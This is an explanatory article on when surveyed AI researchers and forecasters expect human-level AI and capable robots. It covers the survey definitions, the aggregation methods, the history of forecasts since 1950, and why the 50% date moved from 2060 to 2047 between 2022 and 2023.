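# When experts expect human-level AI and capable robots, and how their forecasts moved after 2022

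## What is being forecast, and how survey answers become a date

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when machines will be able to do what people can do. AI researchers have answered this question in surveys since the 1970s. Heads of AI companies, forecasters who compete on accuracy, and modellers who extrapolate from measured trends now answer it too.

The main series of researcher surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran among authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used 1,714 sets of answers to derive a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. Newspapers are likely to report this as "experts expect human-level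 AI by 2047". Understanding that sentence requires knowing what event the respondents had in mind and how their answers were combined into a single year.

### The events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of work. There is no agreed threshold, so a date for AGI means little without a definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch. They also leave out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, so a system could score 100% and still be no use in many jobs.

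Most forecasting surveys ask about work instead. The table sets out three survey targets, along with a definition from robotics.

| Target | What has to be true | Does physical work count? | Feasibility or adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, all of it | Feasibility |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, all of it | Feasibility |
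| AGI in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | An AI system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No | In between: the system must be commercially available, but firms need not have adopted it |
| Embodied AGI | A robot does varied, open-ended real-world tasks as proficiently as a person, and interacts as a person would | Yes | Demonstrated ability, with no condition on cost or adoption |

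High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are terms from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). HLMI covers physical work, though people often take it to be only about software. The "every task" in its definition includes laying bricks and changing a dressing. The 39 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues asked respondents about in 2023 also include physical ones, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, wiring a new house, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. If AI did all office work superbly but no robot could wire a house, HLMI would not have been reached.

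The respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If a machine could drive lorries better and more cheaply than people do, lorry driving counts as automatable, even if no haulier has bought one and the law forbids it. Respondents were to ignore jobs where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. The machine must be cheaper as well as better, so a robot surgeon with a perfect record would not satisfy the definition if it cost more to run than a human surgeon's salary. The HLMI forecast also has a condition that headlines rarely mention. Respondents assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast does not account for a great war or a collapse in research funding.

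Respondents gave even odds of FAOL only in 2116, much later than for machines doing every task, although the two look like the same event described in different ways. Once machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The questionnaires differed in some respects. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The FAOL question also lacked the instruction about undisrupted science. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know which of these differences, if any, caused the gap.

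LEAP is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The thresholds in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP's definition requires the AI to beat a very good professional (judged by 2025 performance) in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the ESPAI wording has only "human workers". But the AI may fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost several times as much as a person, and it needs no body. A footnote on the same page has a shorter version, "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which describes a different event because it raises the human standard and drops the cost limit.

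In the LEAP question, panellists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If experts are slow to agree that a system qualifies, the forecast year should be later than the year the system appears.

The table takes its definition of embodied AGI from *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which borrows the idea of levels from self-driving cars. A Level 1 robot does one task reliably, such as grasping objects. A Level 2 robot can break an instruction into steps that draw on a fixed set of skills. A Level 3 robot handles quite different kinds of task but is not reliable on new ones, while a Level 4 robot generalises to a broad range of tasks it has never met. Level 5 is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of people's daily needs. Wang and Sun placed the robots of early 2025 between Levels 1 and 2. Their definition does not include price,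 so a household robot that cost ten million dollars could qualify as embodied AGI without helping to bring about HLMI.

"Human-level" also doesn't specify which humans. LEAP uses a 90th-percentile professional, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. A system could meet that standard years before it outperformed the top tenth of lawyers. ESPAI respondents had to decide for themselves which humans to use as the comparison.

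### From three answers to one curve

Each ESPAI respondent forecast HLMI by giving three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year. The organisers randomly assigned each person one of two formats and kept that format for them throughout. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes both formats for the HLMI question. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL, the last figure was 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.) Both formats produce three points on a chart of probability against year.

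Grace and colleagues then discarded answers in which the probability fell in later years, since an event cannot become less likely to have happened as time passes. They kept answers of "never", and in 2023 entered them as 100 million years.

The researchers then fitted a curve through each person's three points. As *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains, these curves, unlike the raw answers, can be averaged across people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. They also allow comparison between survey rounds, because "in 20 years" meant 2042 to a respondent in 2022 and 2043 to one in 2023.

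The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative form starts at 0% on the day of the survey, never falls, and climbs towards 100%. At *t* years from the survey, the height of the underlying density (how much of the probability falls around that moment) is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*)

and the two parameters are the shape, *k*, and the scale, *θ*. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis: double it, and every date on the curve lies twice as far off. The shape governs how the odds change while one waits. With a shape of 1, the chance of HLMI arriving next year, given that it hasn't come yet, is the same every year. With a shape above 1 that chance starts low and grows, which suits someone who thinks the technology still needs work. A shape below 1 means the chance starts high and falls away.

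A respondent might answer 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which were the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions in 2023. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers closely, reaching 10% at about 5 years, 50% at about 20 and 90% at about 53.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's points but generally not all three. The fitting procedure therefore chooses the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. The result is usually acceptable, but occasionally it misrepresents someone badly. Adamczewski found a respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He refitted the whole survey with more flexible curves that pass through all three points,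 and the combined result barely changed, so the choice of curve probably matters little here. A gamma curve also can't represent a lasting chance that machines never reach the milestone, because it always approaches 100% eventually.

In the last step, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities on all respondents' curves for each future year. These means form the aggregate forecast, and the 50% year is the year in which it crosses 50%. They averaged probabilities rather than years because a few people who answer "never", entered as 100 million years, would dominate any average of years. In 2023, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. A single respondent has much less effect on an average of probabilities, because each answer must lie between 0% and 100%.

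### Three people and the year 2047

Suppose only three people had answered in 2023, and their fitted curves gave HLMI a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by 2047. The mean is (95 + 40 + 15) / 3 = 50%, so 2047 would be the aggregate 50% year, even though only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then.

If the three people's curves have shapes of 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, they reach 50% in about 2029, 2053 and 2082. Those years differ from the aggregate date of 2047 by 18, 6 and 35 years. For 2035, the curves give 78%, 18% and 5%, so the aggregate is about 34%, and most of that comes from the first person. Three people who nearly agreed, giving 52%, 50% and 48% for 2047, would have produced the same aggregate date.

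If the analyst had taken the median answer for each year instead of the mean, the 50% year would have been 2053. In the real data, the averaging method and question format can shift some dates by a decade or more.

The actual respondents were more like the trio who disagreed. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048. Published charts can hide this disagreement. The shaded band around the aggregate curve in Grace and colleagues is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it narrows as more people reply, whether or not they agree. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger.

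### Reading a 50% year

A 50% year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Even if every expert agreed on it, it would not be a prediction that the event happens in that year. In the 2023 aggregate forecast for HLMI, the chance reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. It rises by just under two percentage points a year between 2031 and 2047, and by about half a point a year from then until 2110, so the chance that HLMI arrives in 2047 itself is roughly 1%.

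The curve is also lopsided. The probability takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 63 to reach 80%. Summarizing it as "2047, give or take a couple of decades" would leave out the large share of the probability that lies in later years. The forecast is consistent with HLMI arriving in 2032, or with it still not existing in 2080. Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% year alone and prefers to give two points. For HLMI, that means "a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110", which is clumsier than "by 2047" but much harder to misread.

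Some published years are conditional and need a further correction. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. *If* that happened, the median year was 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The same experts gave 2065 as the year by which the conditional chance reaches 75%, or 60% overall. The unconditional 50% year should therefore fall roughly between 2050 and 2065, though medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are close but not directly comparable, because the LEAP year leaves out physical work and assumes that AGI comes this century, while the ESPAI year does neither.

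## Forecasts before ChatGPT, from the first predictions to mid-2022

For the first two decades of AI research, forecasts came from individuals, who usually gave a single date with no probability. The famous forecasts were mostly wrong and gave the field a lasting reputation for optimism. Surveys began in 1972 but became common only after 2006, and their respondents were more cautious. In the main surveys from 2016 to the summer of 2022, machine-learning authors consistently gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2060.

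### The early predictions

Alan Turing made the first well-known forecast in 1950. He thought that by 2000 a machine would fool the judge 30% of the time in his conversation test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. No machine could do this by 2000. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its history of AI forecasts with Turing's.

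Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. The forecast failed either way, though Simon claimed less than the sentence suggests. In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. He was predicting that machines would be able to do all work, not that they would do it all more cheaply than people, which HLMI also requires. His 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was less ambiguous, and that took forty years.

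The most extreme of the famous predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which also gives Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky's own writing is safer evidence. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also wrong by any ordinary definition of a generation.

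Some of the pioneers revised their forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, gave a range of five to 500 years. Muehlhauser concludes from his reading of the histories that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders.

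Famous predictions are a poor sample of what a field believes, and one poll from this period gives a different picture. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They had estimated in 1972 how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". One person answered 10 years, 17 answered 20, 19 answered 50, and 25 answered more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts.)

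If the answers are taken at face value, 44 of the 62 (71%) expected a wait of 50 years or more, which meant 2022 or later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reads the poll this way. Muehlhauser treats the answers as ranges, so that "50" means between 20 and 50 years, and by his count only 42% expected to wait longer than 50. On both readings, hardly anyone in 1972 expected human-level AI within ten years, and the typical answer was well over 25 years.

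### Is it always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one. They then counted the years from each prediction to its predicted date.

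Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date twenty years away suits the forecaster because it is near enough to make the work sound important but far enough off that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

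They concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting human-level AI. This fitted psychologists' finding that expert judgment is good where people get quick feedback on their guesses and poor where they get none. The only feedback anyone had received on forecasts of human-level AI came when a predicted date passed without it.

However, the comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. This would count an AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec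 each appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by each forecaster's actual field, in a comment that Grace published with her correction. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of the dates were 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers, and 13% for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The dates still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead after the correction, but much less so among the other AI researchers, nearly as many of whom (23%) gave dates more than 75 years away.

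A deeper problem with any such database is that it includes only people who chose to publish a date for AI. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the subjects of a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Surveys can at least include people who have not volunteered an opinion.

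### The surveys from 2009 to 2019

The first surveys of this period polled people much like those who had volunteered predictions. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports answers from 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people trying to build general intelligence directly. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), their median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040, and assuming an extra $100 billion in funding changed the dates by only a few years. They expected a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030 and one that could do Nobel-level research by 2045. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than others.

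A vote three years earlier suggests how strong that selection could be. At the 2006 conference marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty chose more than 50 years, and fifty chose never.

Müller and Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, surveyed a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They invited four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They received 170 answers from 549 invitations (31%). They seem to have coined the term "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. This is easier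 to meet than the later ESPAI definition, because the machine need not do every task or work more cheaply than people.

The median 50% year was 2040 overall, and 2050 for both the 29 respondents from the most-cited list and the Greek researchers. Some answers were so far in the future that the mean was 2081, even after Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven people who answered "never". Respondents also selected the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 40%, although neural networks would soon dominate the field.

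Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 reflected who had answered their survey. Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they were the most willing to respond and gave the earliest dates. In January and February 2017, Walsh therefore surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, a mix of conference authors and fellows of a professional society, using the same definition. The AI researchers' median was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065. He also asked 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039, one year earlier than Müller and Bostrom's date.

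In 2017, roboticists did not see human-level AI as much further off than AI researchers did. The four-year gap between their medians is too small to mean much, because respondents chose from a short list of years that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh interpolated both medians between those years. For a 10% chance, the roboticists' forecast was two years earlier than the AI researchers' (2033 against 2035), and for a 90% chance it was nine years later (2118 against 2109). On average, the roboticists said machines might automate 29 of 70 occupations within two decades and the AI researchers said 31, a difference that Walsh found was not statistically significant.

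The first ESPAI had taken place a few months before, in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. They kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes, and they left its subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views. They received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Respondents differed little from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country.

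The respondents' aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. It reached 50% for full automation of labour after 122 years, in 2138 (or 2136, using the abstract's rounded figure of 120 years). The respondents also expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Both forecasts are decades later than the one for HLMI, so it is best not to treat any one of these dates as a considered view.

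In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at ICML, at the general AI conference IJCAI, and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They received 164 complete questionnaires, about 40% of those they sent out. Respondents forecast when AI systems could do a given share of all the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median forecast was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years, or 2068, for 99%. The combined curve for a single broadly capable system gives 2074.

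For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 people, received 524 replies and could use 296 for the forecasts. They defined "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. They also contacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original HLMI definition. Only 49 could be matched to their earlier answers, but their two sets of answers show directly whether the same people had changed their minds. Their aggregate date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic and somewhat better evidence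 that they had not become much more optimistic.

### The 2022 baseline

The second ESPAI ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, closing about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the researchers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and that 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. Almost all the questions, and the definition of HLMI, were the same as in 2016, so the two surveys give the best before-and-after comparison in this period.

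The first published analysis put the 50% year at 2059, and a later AI Impacts table, based on 461 forecasts, put it at 2060. The 2016 figure was 2061, so the date had moved only one or two years earlier in six years.

| Survey | Who answered | Replies | What machines must do | 50% year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
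| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, 42% from AGI conferences | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 ESPAI | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| The same | The same, a subset | | FAOL: every occupation automatable | 2136–2138 | 120–122 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | AI conference authors | 200 | As Müller and Bostrom | 2061 | 44 |
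| The same | Robotics experts | 101 | As Müller and Bostrom | 2065 | 48 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees at ICML, IJCAI and a human-level AI meeting | 164 (40%) | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 usable | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 |
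| The same | Respondents from 2016, asked again | 49 | HLMI | 2076 (2062 in 2016) | 57 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 ESPAI | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2059–2060 | 37–38 |

Differences of a few years between rows mean little, because the researchers combined the answers in different ways. For example, the 2016 ESPAI data give 2061 by the organisers' method and 2058 by the method Zhang and colleagues preferred. The larger gap, between about 2040 in the first two rows and 2060 or later from 2016 on, is probably mostly due to who answered. The stricter ESPAI definition cannot be the main cause, since Walsh used the easier one and also got 2061.

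The waits in the mainstream surveys also differ greatly from those in Armstrong and Sotala's database, where individual forecasters often chose a date about twenty years ahead. Conference authors who received an unexpected questionnaire were much less likely to do so, and from 2016 onwards no group of researchers in the table gave a 50% year less than 37 years away.

### Why the date hardly moved

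In the six years between the two ESPAI rounds, AI progressed from AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, to language models such as GPT-3 that could write passable essays. Walsh thought that by 2017, advances in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might already have led researchers to predict earlier dates. The aggregate forecast stayed flat between the rounds, and a natural reading is that researchers failed to notice the progress.

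That reading is too harsh, because a predicted date should not change when events go as expected. Someone who expected a 45-year wait in 2016, and then saw the progress they expected, would in 2022 expect to wait another 39 years. Respondents in 2022 actually expected about 37. AI Impacts correctly said the timeline had shortened by about eight years in six years, but six of those eight years are just the passage of time.

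If the 50% year stays the same as time passes without HLMI, forecasters have become slightly more optimistic about progress. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Suppose 7% of the probability lay before mid-2022. Once those years had passed without HLMI, the remaining 93% has to be rescaled to 100%, so the new 50% year is where the old curve reached 7 + 93/2 = 53.5%, a few years after 2061. A group that had learned only that HLMI had not arrived since 2016 should therefore have moved its 50% year later. The 10% year did move later, from 2025 to 2029, but the 50% year moved slightly earlier.

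The 2016 respondents also already expected rapid progress. 67% said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 10% said the opposite. They expected 20 of 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years. Because their forecasts already included rapid progress on narrow tasks, seeing that progress happen was no reason to change their dates for human-level AI.

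Some AI progress did surprise the experts, which makes it harder to explain why their forecasts for human-level AI did not come forward. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts for several narrower milestones had come forward sharply by 2019. The year by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of the new language models. (The 2059 figure is Zhang and colleagues' recalculation; Grace and colleagues originally published 2049.) The dates for assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song also came forward.

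One explanation is that HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest ones. A respondent who expects plumbing or original mathematics to be automated last would learn little about that date from a machine that writes novels. This fits well with the answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected, in which the final few per cent of tasks doubled the expected wait.

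In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about a much easier target than HLMI, 90% of tasks instead of all of them, and still got 2060. If people were reasoning from the hardest tasks, that date should have been well before the one for HLMI. Either researchers had grown more pessimistic since 2016, as answers from the small re-interviewed panel suggest, or they paid little attention to the threshold and gave their general sense of when "human-level AI" might come. The second seems more likely, because Zhang's new respondents saw only one definition of human-level AI, whereas Gruetzemacher's saw the 50%, 90% and 99% thresholds one after another, which invites people to space their answers out. A general impression like this can stay the same despite a lot of news about particular tasks.

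Changes in who responded to each round could also hide a shift in opinion. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America, so a different mix of regions could move the overall date several years either way even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing answers from the same people avoids this problem, and the 49 respondents whose 2016 and 2019 answers could be matched showed no sign of a large shift towards earlier dates. But that is a small sample, and their 2019 answers cannot rule out such a shift by 2022. AI Impacts contacted the earlier respondents again in 2022, but its summary of that round gives no separate HLMI date for them.

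## How AI researchers' forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023

AI researchers' forecast of the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts repeated the survey between 5 and 24 October 2023, about fourteen months after the 2022 round, and the forecast moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

### The 2023 survey

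The 2023 survey was almost four times the size of the 2022 one. The organisers wrote to all NeurIPS and ICML authors, rather than a random half as in 2022, and added authors at four more leading venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). A pilot showed that more people replied when offered $50, so the organisers offered it to everyone. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a 15% response rate. Nearly all the questions were the same, though AI Impacts changed their order and flow somewhat.

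In Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour (FAOL) all moved earlier.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Wait in 2022 and in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 7 years, then 4 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 37 years, then 24 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 28 years, then 14 |
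| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 142 years, then 93 |

More than half of the 48-year fall in the FAOL date only reverses a 26-year rise between 2016 and 2022. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 2116 date makes no sense beside 2047 and is useful only for comparison with other rounds that used the same wording. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the 2016 and 2022 figures are based on only 97 and 202 answers.

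Both of the years by which respondents gave a 10% chance of arrival were still slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, so the 2016 respondents thought very early arrival a little more likely. The probability respondents gave to arrival in the 2030s and 2040s grew.

Grace and colleagues tested whether the shift could be chance using Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after trimming the highest and lowest answers from each, so that a few people who say "never" can't determine the result. They ran it only on the fixed-probabilities answers, where respondents had named a number of years. The trimmed average wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years (*p* = .0001). For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval of 13 to 62 years (*p* = .0052). The HLMI shift is therefore very unlikely to be sampling noise. The FAOL shift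 is probably real too, but its size is much less certain.

### Single tasks hardly moved

Respondents also forecast when AI could do particular tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Each person received four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common. The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each task moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

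The changes since 2016 are stranger, because by 2023 forecasts for most of the tasks that can be compared had moved later, while the date for machines doing *every* task had moved fourteen years earlier. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks across all three rounds, and respondents in 2023 placed 15 of them later than respondents in 2016 had. (Their January 2024 preprint describes all 32 tasks as shared with 2016, but the journal version compares only 18.)

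Part of the 2016 comparison is an artefact of the survey question, which asks how many years remain, so a respondent in October 2023 can't give a year before 2023. If the 2016 respondents had expected AI to do a task by 2020, and it did so that year, the task's 50% year in the 2023 survey would still be late 2023 at the earliest, and the task would count as having "moved later". Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. The 2016 respondents had expected most of their milestones within ten years, so some of those dates had probably passed by the 2023 survey.

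But this doesn't explain all the later dates. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for three whole occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. The 2016 dates for those jobs had not yet passed, so the later ones look like real disappointment with progress.

### How a small move and a large one fit together

The one-year shift for the tasks and the thirteen-year shift for HLMI are much closer when measured as proportions of the wait. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24. The 50% wait for FAOL also fell by 35%, and the two 10% waits fell by rather more. If respondents in mid-2022 expected a task in seven years, they expected it in mid-2029. Cutting that wait by 35% leaves about four and a half years, which, counted from October 2023, brings the date forward by just over a year, to spring 2028. Respondents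 in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, so if everyone had simply concluded that AI was moving about 50% faster than they had thought, the forecasts would have moved by something like one year for the tasks and twelve or thirteen for HLMI.

This explains the averages but not the individual items. If respondents had shortened every wait by the same factor, the waits for the most distant tasks should have fallen most. But the 2023 respondents put proving publishable theorems 22 years away, and in the fixed-probabilities answers the estimated change in that wait was zero, plus or minus seven years. The wait for truck driving didn't change either, with a margin of only about two and a half years, so a one-third cut to a ten-year wait should have been visible. The wait for working out the physical laws of a virtual world seems to have grown. By contrast, the wait for the occupation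 "AI researcher" fell by about 22 years. AI Impacts singled out this change and the one for best-selling fiction, where the expected wait more than halved, bringing the expected date to about 2030.

A second possibility is that the list of 32 tasks omits nearly all of the hardest tasks in the economy, which set the date for HLMI. Most of the listed tasks are narrow, and many are games, including Go, StarCraft, poker, Angry Birds and several versions of Atari. The chatbots of 2023 were new because a single system could do a passable job of thousands of things nobody had built it for. A researcher could reasonably expect unlisted tasks to be automated sooner as a result, without changing the forecast for Angry Birds. The large move for "AI researcher", a job made of many different tasks, fits this explanation. The unchanged date for truck driving doesn't count against it, since a chatbot provides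 little evidence about driving trucks.

The less flattering explanation is that respondents were giving a general impression, as they probably did in 2019, and that the impression changed in 2023. The answers give some support for this. Respondents gave 27 years for machines to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics without human help, three years longer than for machines to do every task better than people. Different people answered the two questions, and a problem no human has solved may not count as a task of human workers. Still, respondents don't seem to have estimated individual tasks first and worked out the overall date from those estimates.

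All three explanations are probably partly right. The proportional one explains most of the change in the averages, but how seriously to take the new date depends more on which of the other two had the larger effect. The 2047 date reflects evidence if researchers inferred something about unlisted tasks from the generality of the new systems, but it may reflect rather little if their mood changed, and the survey doesn't show which happened.

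### Did ChatGPT cause the shift?

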